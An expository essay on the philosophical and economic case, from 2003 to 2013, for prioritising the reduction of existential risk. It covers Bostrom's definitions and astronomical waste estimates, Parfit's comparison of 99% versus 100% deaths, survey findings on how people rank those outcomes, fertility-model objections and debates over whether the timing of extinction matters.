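# The case for giving priority to existential risk reduction, 2003 to 2013

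## What is existential risk, and what did its advocates need to show?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early, or will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial intelligence are common examples. Between 2003 and 2013 a small group of philosophers, economists and risk analysts argued that lowering such risks should come before most other ways of doing good. Their central claim was that a very small cut in the chance of extinction can be worth more than a large and certain benefit to people now alive.

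The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quantified the claim in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that leaves room for 10 quadrillion human lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom presented this as the most conservative of several estimates because it leaves out space settlement. If the estimate is right, a project that reduces the risk by that amount, which nobody could measure, does a hundred times as much good as a charity that saves a million people for certain.

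### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk that, if it came about, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Bostrom arrived at the category by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly the group would suffer. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it, while a "terminal" harm kills them or cripples them permanently. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal.

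A global catastrophe is a disaster that does great harm worldwide but from which humanity may recover. Bostrom's examples from 2002 include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. These would kill many of their victims, and Bostrom added that calling them "endurable" did not mean they were acceptable. They differ from existential catastrophes in what remains possible afterwards. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because nobody could be sure that civilization would ever recover from it. He did not count a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan.

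Existential risk also includes more than extinction. Humanity might lose its technology in a collapse and never regain it, or fall under a world government stable enough to block progress forever. It might also reach technological maturity, a level of technology close to the most that is feasible, and waste it. Bostrom's example is a rich civilization of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. This would be true if human beings gradually changed into another kind of creature worth valuing, or if a civilization died with the stars after achieving a good part of what it could.

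By 2013 Bostrom had adjusted the definition to refer to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development. The word "desirable" makes the concept partly moral, as Bostrom acknowledged, because people who disagree about what is worth having will disagree about which futures count as ruined. This is less of a problem for extinction, which is one reason to test the argument on extinction first.

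Under the definition, whether something is a risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to base a decision on what they know at the time.

### Weighing a small chance against a certain benefit

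Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 200,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The first has an expected value of 1,000 lives and the second 2,000. Someone who goes by expected value picks the second, even though it will very probably save nobody. Writing for a general audience in 2013, Beckstead, Singer and Wage applied the same reasoning to extinction. They compared it with a nuclear reactor, arguing that no sane person would ignore the risk of a meltdown because its probability was only 1 in 1,000.

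The multiplication requires a figure for how bad extinction would be, and that depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. A good life that begins in the year 3000 adds as much to the sum as an equally good life today. The loss from extinction therefore includes every good life that would have followed.

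On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. Bostrom (2003) accepted that someone with this view should consider preventing extinction very important but not overriding all other concerns, at least if nobody now alive will live long enough to share in the settlement of space.

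Even someone who accepts the total view can give the future less weight by discounting it. A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. Pure time preference is the part of that rate that reduces the value of later well-being only because it is later. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *Problems for Impartiality*, describes this as standard practice in economists' cost-benefit analysis and uses 1% a year as an example. At that rate, Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives count for about as much as one billion present lives.

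Most advocates of the argument reject pure time preference. An essay in The New York Review of Books on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with Ord in opposing discounting, but warns that giving the future its full weight could oblige people to make enormous sacrifices for those who might exist millions of years from now, to the detriment of the next few centuries.

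### The premises

Bostrom's conclusion takes more than a large number. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, laid out a step-by-step argument for a somewhat broader thesis, and the case for existential risk reduction has a similar structure. Its advocates needed to show that:

1. the future could be very large or very valuable;
2. the lives of later people count;
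3. the risk of existential catastrophe is not negligible;
4. people can reduce that risk;
5. no other action does as much good.

If there is only a one in ten chance that humanity lasts a billion years, the expected number of future lives falls by a factor of ten but is still huge. However, a high risk of extinction makes such a long future unlikely if the risk continues. In an example from the essay in The New York Review of Books, humanity faces a one in six chance of destruction in this century and every later one, so its expected survival is about six centuries. An advocate who stresses how dangerous the present is must therefore give some reason to think that later centuries will be much safer. Bostrom offered a few reasons, including that a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization spread over many.

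A person can believe that extinction would be terrible without believing that preventing it should take priority. Many moral outlooks support the first belief. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Adams's view gives a reason to keep the project going, but it doesn't assign each future life a value that could be multiplied by 10 quadrillion. Bostrom conceded that the degree of priority may vary substantially from one moral theory to another. Some philosophers deny even that extinction matters much. Bostrom mentions James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, provided that this does not happen too soon.

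The probability estimates were openly subjective. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, without tying the figure to a particular century. By 2013 he described 10 to 20% for the present century as typical among those who had studied the question, and cited an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophic risks, with a median of 19% for extinction by 2100. People who choose to study catastrophe may well be more worried about it than other experts, and Bostrom warned that they might not be representative. But the argument can still hold if these estimates are far too high. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, allowed that the probabilities may be very low and held that the expected value of prevention could still be high, since it represents the value of all future human lives. With lower probabilities,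 the conclusion depends more on the size of the future and on trusting expected value in extreme cases.

It is harder to establish that anyone can reduce the risk. Bostrom could point to some modest and fairly cheap measures, such as mapping the asteroids that pass near Earth. Beckstead suggested that making the future even one millionth better, in expectation, would be enough for the argument. But an effort might raise the risk instead of lowering it, and with stakes this large, such a mistake would matter as much as a success. Humanity also cannot learn by trial and error from its own extinction. Bostrom worried that governments might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that the net result could easily be more existential risk.

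Showing that existential risk reduction should come before every other good cause is the most demanding part of the argument, and a case for spending more on prevention does not require it. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis alone implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. To put existential risk first among all causes, an advocate must also show that reducing it takes priority over other ways of improving the same vast future. Beckstead thought that lasting improvements in values or institutions might matter as much, and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, has since proposed making good futures even better as an alternative to concentrating on survival.

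Neither Bostrom nor Beckstead offered a complete guide to conduct, covering such things as what a parent owes a child or a doctor owes a patient. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Beckstead wrote about priorities for the world in general, set aside questions of justice and special obligation, and said he was not highly confident in his thesis.

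### The authors and their texts

Two earlier writers had treated extinction as a moral problem of its own. The American journalist Jonathan Schell wrote about nuclear war, which he feared might destroy the ozone layer and humanity with it. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he separated the loss of future people from the deaths of present ones by imagining a substance that sterilizes everyone on Earth but does no other harm. Nobody would die any sooner, but the species would die out.

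In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) reached a more absolute conclusion than Bostrom or Matheny did. He held that the stake is, humanly speaking, infinite, that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity," and that people must therefore treat the possibility of extinction in a nuclear war as though it were a certainty. This is a powerful case against nuclear weapons but a poor method for setting priorities, because if the stake is infinite, a policy that removes half of the risk has the same expected value as one that removes a thousandth of it. The two policies can be compared if the stake is large but finite.

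The philosopher John Leslie widened the subject beyond nuclear war. *The End of the World* (Leslie 1996) surveyed threats from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. In a newspaper article that year, *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996), he reported that the doomsday argument had persuaded him to raise his estimate of the chance of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%. On this argument, each of us is a random sample from all the people who will ever live, so we would be unlikely to find ourselves this early if a vast number were still to come. Bostrom considered it a mistake to apply this reasoning to humanity's actual situation. In *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), Leslie also counted among the threats to humanity the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence.

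The main texts of the argument itself span three decades, with most of them falling in the last ten years:

- 1984: Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, ended *Reasons and Persons* by asking how much worse it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone than to kill 99% of people.
- 2003: Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, compared the cost of settling space late with the risk of never settling it at all.
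- 2004: Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, brought cost-benefit analysis to bear on extinction risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*.
- 2007: Matheny, a health economist and doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts.
- 2008: The economist Robin Hanson studied how disasters can grow into social collapse. Hanson (2008), in *Catastrophe, social collapse, and human extinction*, asked what would allow a few survivors to rebuild.
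- 2009: Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derived a limit on acceptable risk from three obligations to later generations.
- 2013: Bostrom restated the definition and the maxipok rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.
- 2013: Beckstead, in a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, proposed a wider aim: to do what is best for the path that humanity's descendants will follow over millions of years or more.

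Several of these people commented on one another's drafts. Bostrom thanks Hanson and Leslie in his 2002 paper, Hanson thanks Matheny, and Beckstead thanks both Bostrom and Parfit. Beckstead had also recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, when Muehlhauser interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013). The agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than the number of texts might suggest. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) continues their line of argument. It cites Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents, and aims to reach a similar conclusion from a much broader set of moral and empirical views.

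## Is the death of everyone far worse than the death of 99 percent?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the death of 99% or the one between the death of 99% and the death of everyone. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second to be "very much greater." Bostrom quotes the passage at length.

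Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. He said the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, as Bostrom later did, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilization were a day, Parfit wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed. This is correct, since 10,000 years is to a billion years as 0.86 seconds is to a day.

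The argument has three premises:

1. If nothing destroys humanity, it could last for a large part of that billion years.
2. The survivors of a war that kills 99% would recover, both in numbers and in civilization.
3. Later lives would mostly be good, and a good life counts for as much whenever someone lives it.

Suppose 10 billion people are alive now and another 10 billion would live in each later century. A war that kills 99% of people now alive causes 9.9 billion deaths, and killing the survivors as well adds 100 million. If we count only people now alive, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

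If later generations also count, and the survivors need 1,000 years to recover, the toll of the 99% war rises by 100 billion lives, to about 110 billion. This figure overstates the loss because it ignores everyone born during the recovery. Killing the survivors too would prevent all the lives that would have followed the recovery, about 100 quadrillion over a billion years. The step from 99% to 100% is then roughly 900,000 times as large as the step from peace to 99%.

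With these numbers, the step from 99% to 100% is the larger one even if humanity would last only about 11 centuries after the recovery. Parfit needed the billion years to show that it is very much larger.

His argument also requires that recovery be likely. Suppose the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering and will otherwise die out. The 99% war then destroys a tenth of humanity's expected future, and killing the survivors destroys the other nine tenths, so the second loss is only nine times as large as the first. If the chance of recovery is 50%, the two losses are equal. If it is lower, the 99% war destroys most of the expected future, so the common opinion is correct, though not for the reason people usually hold it. The chance of recovery depends on the kind of collapse that Hanson studied in 2008.

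Bostrom used the comparison to correct the natural mistake of imagining extinction as something a bit worse than the world wars or the Spanish flu. Those disasters hardly show on a graph of world population over the past century, and even a sudden plunge on such a graph would leave out most of what makes extinction bad, which is the loss of everything that would have come later. Matheny relied on the same difference between killing 99% and 100% of people when he estimated the value of asteroid defence.

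### Sagan's estimate of the lives at stake

The astronomer Carl Sagan had made a similar calculation a year before Parfit's book. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) reported research by himself and four colleagues on what became known as nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities and dust from the explosions could block sunlight and bring a long period of cold and darkness, even to countries far from the fighting. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war. Forty biologists assessed the findings and concluded that nobody could rule out human extinction.

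Some people had argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only a factor of about ten. Sagan thought it was far greater because a war that ends the species also prevents all later births. He assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years and a future of 10 million years, which he gave as typical for a successful species. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, with about 5 billion people in each, or 500 trillion people. Sagan concluded that the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions.

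Sagan assumed a future a hundred times shorter than Parfit's but reached much the same conclusion. Recovery is also more plausible in his comparison, because a war that kills several hundred million people leaves most of humanity alive. But he compared the 500 trillion future lives lost through extinction with only the immediate deaths in the smaller war, as if that war would not affect the size of later generations. He also listed other measures of the loss from extinction, including culture, science and the significance of the lives of all our ancestors who contributed to the future of their descendants.

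### How people rank the two steps

Parfit offered no data on what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put his question to samples of the British and American public, to Oxford students, and to people who considered existential risk the most important cause. They recruited the last group through online groups about existential risk and a newsletter on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

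The researchers changed Parfit's "peace" to "no catastrophe" and his nuclear war to an unspecified catastrophe. They also changed the death toll of the partial catastrophe from 99% to 80%, which makes a recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last, and the researchers asked only these people which difference was greater. The table gives the percentage of them who agreed with Parfit that the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

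| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
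| Survivors recover and humanity has a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about common opinion. More than three quarters of the British and American participants thought that the partial catastrophe made a greater difference than the final step to extinction. The result is more striking because the partial catastrophe killed 80% of people, not 99% as in Parfit's version. That change should have made participants more likely to agree with Parfit that the final step makes the greater difference, since the partial catastrophe killed only four times as many people as the final step, rather than 99 times as many.

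Schubert and colleagues used the zebra and sterilization versions to test whether sympathy for the victims explains this. They expected people to think less about immediate harm if the victims were animals, or if nobody died. Schell had imagined the sterilization case in 1982. Both changes moved answers towards Parfit's, although the effect of sterilization in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance.

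The reminder worked about as well as either of those changes in both countries. Participants read that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, and that extinction would rule this out. Much of the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to come from what people have in mind when they answer. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since it included bold type telling participants what to consider.

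In the version with the very good future, all of Parfit's factual premises hold. Humanity returns to its original size after the partial catastrophe and then lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still found the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying greater than the step from 80% to everyone. They may have misjudged the scale of the loss, or they may not accept that the good lives of people not yet born can outweigh billions of deaths. The second would be a moral disagreement, which more information about the future would not settle.

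Participants who did better on a test of whether people check their intuitive answers were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. This fits the idea that reflection makes people more likely to accept his view, but it is weak evidence that the view is true. The 86% figure for people devoted to reducing existential risk is also hard to interpret, because it comes from only 28 people, many of whom had probably met the argument before.

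Even people who think extinction would be very bad do not necessarily think preventing it should come first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two thirds of their American participants thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. The median American estimate of its probability this century was 5%. Asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

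Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about human extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median probability at which people said preventing extinction should be the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no significant difference to how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change their priorities either.

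### What if the population never recovers?

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept Parfit's ethics, including the total view, for the sake of argument. They also grant that most lives probably lie in the far future, but they object to the premise that the survivors recover. The number of people in later centuries depends on how many children the survivors have, and most standard models of fertility do not guarantee that a smaller population will grow back.

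Their main example is a nuclear war that kills half of all people and destroys half of the world's capital, such as machines and factories. Each surviving worker has as much equipment as before, so wages stay the same. In economic models of fertility, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population. The survivors therefore have as many children each as they would have had without the war, and the population permanently stays at half of what it would have been.

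The same reasoning reverses Parfit's ranking. Suppose his war destroys 99% of the capital along with 99% of the people. In the world of 10 billion described earlier, each later century then has 100 million lives instead of 10 billion. Over a billion years, the 99% war reduces the number of lives by about 99 quadrillion, and killing the survivors eliminates the remaining 1 quadrillion. The difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the 99% war and killing everyone, as it was when only the people now alive counted.

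Alexandrie and Eden then ask where a donor's money does the most good. They assume that governments care only about people now alive, and that they divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. Extinction would kill twice as many people as a war that kills half of humanity, so an extra dollar must reduce the probability of the war by twice as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction. For a donor who counts all generations, the war would destroy half of the future, but a dollar reduces its probability twice as much, so preventing the war and preventing extinction are equally cost-effective.

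More generally, the value of the donor's extra dollar is proportional to this ratio:

*share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost*

Extinction kills everyone and prevents all future lives, so the ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of people killed is 1. The ratio is also 1 for any disaster that permanently shrinks the population by the same proportion as it kills. If the population recovers, the ratio falls below 1, and it approaches zero if nearly all future generations live after the recovery. In that case, extinction deserves the priority that Parfit's followers give it.

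A disaster that kills people but spares the capital, as a pandemic might, has different effects in different models:

- **Social norms.** If custom determines family size, a change in wages makes no difference. The loss is permanent and proportional, and the ratio is 1.
- **The Barro-Becker model.** Economists commonly use this model to study modern fertility. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but higher wages also make time away from work more expensive, which discourages having them. With standard values for the model's parameters, a population partly recovers from a loss below 13% but shrinks further after a larger one. The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding more from this than that such disasters could exist.
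- **The Malthusian model.** Natural resources such as land limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more of them, grows richer and has more children, until the population is back at its old size. This is the only one of the three models that restores Parfit's ranking.

Economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden suggest two ways it might apply again. Evolution could favour people who want large families, or artificial intelligence could make machine labour and capital grow so fast that energy or land runs short.

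Even in a Malthusian world, the number of deaths is a poor guide to the long-run loss. A plague that kills 99% of people and leaves the land intact destroys little of the future if the survivors recover. If farmland limits the population, a war that permanently ruins half of it destroys half of the future, even if the war kills far fewer people.

In the other models, small benefits can have enormous consequences because they never fade. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that saves a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital so that capital per head doesn't fall. They calculate that if the resulting increase in population lasts as long as humanity does, each $100 adds about 275 billion future lives. That is more than 1,000 times the estimate for biosecurity in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They don't mean the figure literally, and its size is a good reason to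 doubt that these models can describe the distant future.

For the loss to be permanent, the survivors' descendants must never catch up with the population that would have existed without the war. They have a long time to catch up. A population that grows by 0.1% a year increases a hundredfold in about 4,600 years. If the Earth can support only a limited number of people, and the population would eventually have reached that limit without the war, then the survivors' descendants can reach it too, only later. Fertility is now low in many rich and middle-income countries. If it instead stays below replacement everywhere, the population will shrink towards zero even without a war, so a war would not destroy a vast future.

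Alexandrie and Eden mention a related reply in a footnote, that Malthusian futures may contain so many people that they dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a Malthusian future with 100 quadrillion lives, and a 90% chance of a future with 10 trillion lives in which losses are permanent. On the earlier assumptions about recovery, going from 99% dead to 100% still loses about 1,000 times as many expected lives as going from peace to 99% dead.

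This is a good defence of Parfit's ranking for someone willing to base it on the less likely future. It is less effective against the claim about priorities, because Alexandrie and Eden need only one affordable way of preventing permanent damage short of extinction, and protecting farmland could be one in a Malthusian world.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Everyone now alive will die even if humanity survives, and Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many will die horribly and before their time. Extinction seems to differ in that it leaves no survivors. James Lenman doubted that this difference matters as much as Parfit thought.

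Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argued that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when humanity ends. Humanity cannot last forever, so some generation must be the last. Its members will suffer a particular misfortune, because many of the things people care about need successors to carry them on. Lenman compared this to the disappointment of a couple who planned to have children and find they cannot. Postponing extinction passes this misfortune from one generation to another. People have good personal reasons to want successors, but in Lenman's view these reasons do not make a longer human history impersonally better.

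In *A good exit*, Handfield points out an asymmetry. If humanity ends now, the present generation loses its successors. If it ends later, a different generation suffers that loss, but the delay has not made its members worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. On this view, the interests of individuals always favour delay. This is an effective reply to Lenman's claim that the date makes no difference, and it doesn't assume that creating happy people is good. But it counts only the frustrated hopes of the people who would otherwise be last, so it cannot support Parfit's "very much greater."

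A stronger reply starts from the ordinary explanation of why death is bad, which Handfield also uses. Death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would have had if they had lived longer. Everyone dies eventually, yet it matters a great deal whether someone dies at 20 or at 80. Similarly, if humanity ends this century instead of a million years from now, everything good in the years between is lost. That loss is just as great even though some generation must be the last.

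The comparison is imperfect because a person who dies at 20 misses the next 60 years, whereas early extinction means that most of the people who would have enjoyed the lost years never exist. Lenman could answer that their absence deprives nobody of anything. Parfit's side must then defend the premise that good lives add value even if nobody would be worse off without them. Handfield does not think this premise always favours survival, because the longer humanity lasts, the more likely life is to become so bad that an earlier end would be better on impartial grounds.

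Other philosophers explain why extinction is bad without adding up happy lives. Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), considers the view that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response is to sustain it. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business incomplete. On either view, a war that leaves 1% of people alive differs greatly from one that leaves nobody, since the survivors keep humanity in existence and can return to its unfinished work. But like Adams's idea of a shared project, neither view measures how bad extinction is with a number that can be multiplied.

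## Why did Bostrom conclude in 2003 that safety matters more than speed?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should worry first about whether humanity ever settles space, and only then about when. The paper also set out the case for speed. If extinction is so bad because it destroys a long future, reaching that future quickly can seem just as urgent. Stars are burning now with nobody to use their light. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with good lives, so every year before humanity settles space is a loss, which Bostrom thought was enormous.

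The paper circulated before its publication in 2003. In June 2002 Walker (2002), the editor of the Journal of Evolution and Technology, announced it in *Practical Cosmology Symposium* as one of the first two papers in an online symposium. The other was by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, who had also estimated the loss from delay but drew a different conclusion.

### How many lives does delay cost?

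Bostrom's estimates cover the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took it to contain about 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars. For his first estimate, he assumed that a computer can run a conscious mind. A planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Bostrom thought that simulating realistic surroundings for these minds would take little more computing power.

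The second estimate is more cautious and assumes only biological people, with 10¹⁰ (10 billion) of them living around an average star.

| | Minds on computers | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star can support | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

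The fourth row follows from the third if each life lasts a century. Dividing the fourth row by the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century gives the last row. Even on the cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people alive today.

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of his symposium paper, Ćirković put the loss much higher, at about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century. He started from the energy that the supercluster's stars give off and assumed that a civilization could use a tenth of it for computing, with each bit of information taking only the minimum energy physics allows. This gives 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits per century, which he divided by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being.

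Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he set aside this figure, which requires people to turn wasted energy into something useful far more efficiently than any known technology could. Ćirković's figure also overstates the number of lives. Dyson derived his 10²³ bits from the energy a human body uses in about one second of awareness, so the figure counts seconds of experience. Dividing it by the 3 billion seconds in a century-long life gives about 10³⁷ lives, somewhat fewer than in Bostrom's first estimate.

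### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

On their own, these numbers are a reason to hurry. Anyone who brought settlement forward by one second would make room for more lives than any ordinary charity could save. Ćirković reached a similar conclusion. He imagined a civilization that believes it has unlimited time, then discovers that the expansion of its universe is accelerating and will put distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He argued that such a civilization should start settling space early, and warned that too much caution about space might deprive humanity of a substantial fraction of all the experiences it could have had.

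Bostrom argued that delaying space settlement would lose only a small fraction of the future, because galaxies last for billions of years and anything people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by years or decades. A century's delay would eliminate one ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

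He did not spell out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a settled future would last *T* years and be equally valuable in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to enjoy it. A safety measure raises that probability by Δ but delays settlement by *d* years. Without the measure, the expected number of years is *pT*. With it, the number is (*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

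*d* = *T* × Δ ÷ (*p* + Δ)

If *T* is a billion years and the measure raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, the acceptable delay *d* is exactly 10 million years. It is larger if the future is longer or survival is less likely to begin with. For example, it is 20 million years if the measure raises the chance from 49% to 50%.

The number of lives per year does not appear in the formula because it changes the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. The choice between speed and safety is therefore the same whether a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives or 10²³, and depends only on the length of the future. Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, that they could simplify their principle to "Minimize existential risk!" He dealt separately with person-affecting views, on which speed can matter more.

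By the same formula, if the future lasts a billion years, reaching it one year earlier is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a billion. Ord suggests in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that advancing all human progress by a year might take something like a year's effort from everyone alive. It seems very likely that the same effort could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

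Other writers have estimated the fraction of humanity's potential that delay would lose. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, argued that because the universe is at least about 10 billion years old, the value within humanity's reach should not be shrinking by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. If stars and galaxies were being lost much faster than that, few would be left by now. At Christiano's rate, a ten-year delay loses at most a billionth of the total. A 0.1% risk of extinction during the same ten years means an expected loss of a thousandth of the total, which is a million times as much.

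Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, used the expansion of the universe to put the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. The region that humanity could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year, so its volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion. Ord's figure is about twice Christiano's limit, a small difference for estimates this rough. At Ord's rate, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure of 10 million was cautious.

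### Can humanity settle space, and would the lives be good?

Nobody has shown that people or machines can travel to other stars and build civilizations there. If humanity can never leave the Solar System, the number of stars in Bostrom's estimates falls from 10 trillion to one, and the astronomical waste almost disappears. Safety would still matter more than speed, because the Earth alone may stay habitable for about a billion years. Even if humanity lasts only a million years, which is typical for a species, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

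Uncertainty about whether humanity can settle space reduces the expected loss from settling late and the expected loss from never settling by the same proportion, so it does not strengthen the case for speed.

Other civilizations would complicate the comparison further. Ćirković assumed that humanity is the first technological civilization in the supercluster. If others would settle the same stars anyway, human extinction would not leave those stars unused, and the loss would depend on how much better humanity would have used them. Humanity could also lose more by arriving late than Bostrom's calculation allows, because another civilization might already have settled the stars.

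The larger of his two estimates, unlike the biological one, also requires that computers can have experiences. Neither estimate shows that the future lives it counts would be good. If they were bad on average, preventing them would be a benefit, and Bostrom's argument would favour both delay and extinction.

Bostrom allowed well-being to consist of things other than pleasure, such as meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. His argument assumed, as the total view does, that the value of good lives adds up and that lives count equally whenever people live them, but he thought he could relax both assumptions somewhat. For example, part of the value might come from diversity, which grows more slowly as the population increases, as long as another significant part keeps adding up.

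He also thought that the loss from delay would remain enormous with some discounting of the future. His 10-million-year figure is much more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole settled future by one year reduces its present value by about 1%, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year.

### Can faster progress make humanity safer?

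Bostrom's comparison treats delay and risk as separate quantities, but waiting can itself be dangerous. Suppose existing dangers, such as weapons, have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year. A century's delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, which on Bostrom's figures is as bad as 10 million years of delay without added risk. Ćirković had noticed this connection, arguing that civilizations are more vulnerable before they spread through space and that his own estimate of the loss from delay was therefore too low. Someone who accepts Bostrom's priority for safety could therefore still have a reason to avoid delay.

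Ord shows that the value of hurrying depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose all progress arrives one year early. If the end comes at a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains one at the level it has reached by the end. The benefit is roughly

*(value per year at the end − value per year now) × years gained*

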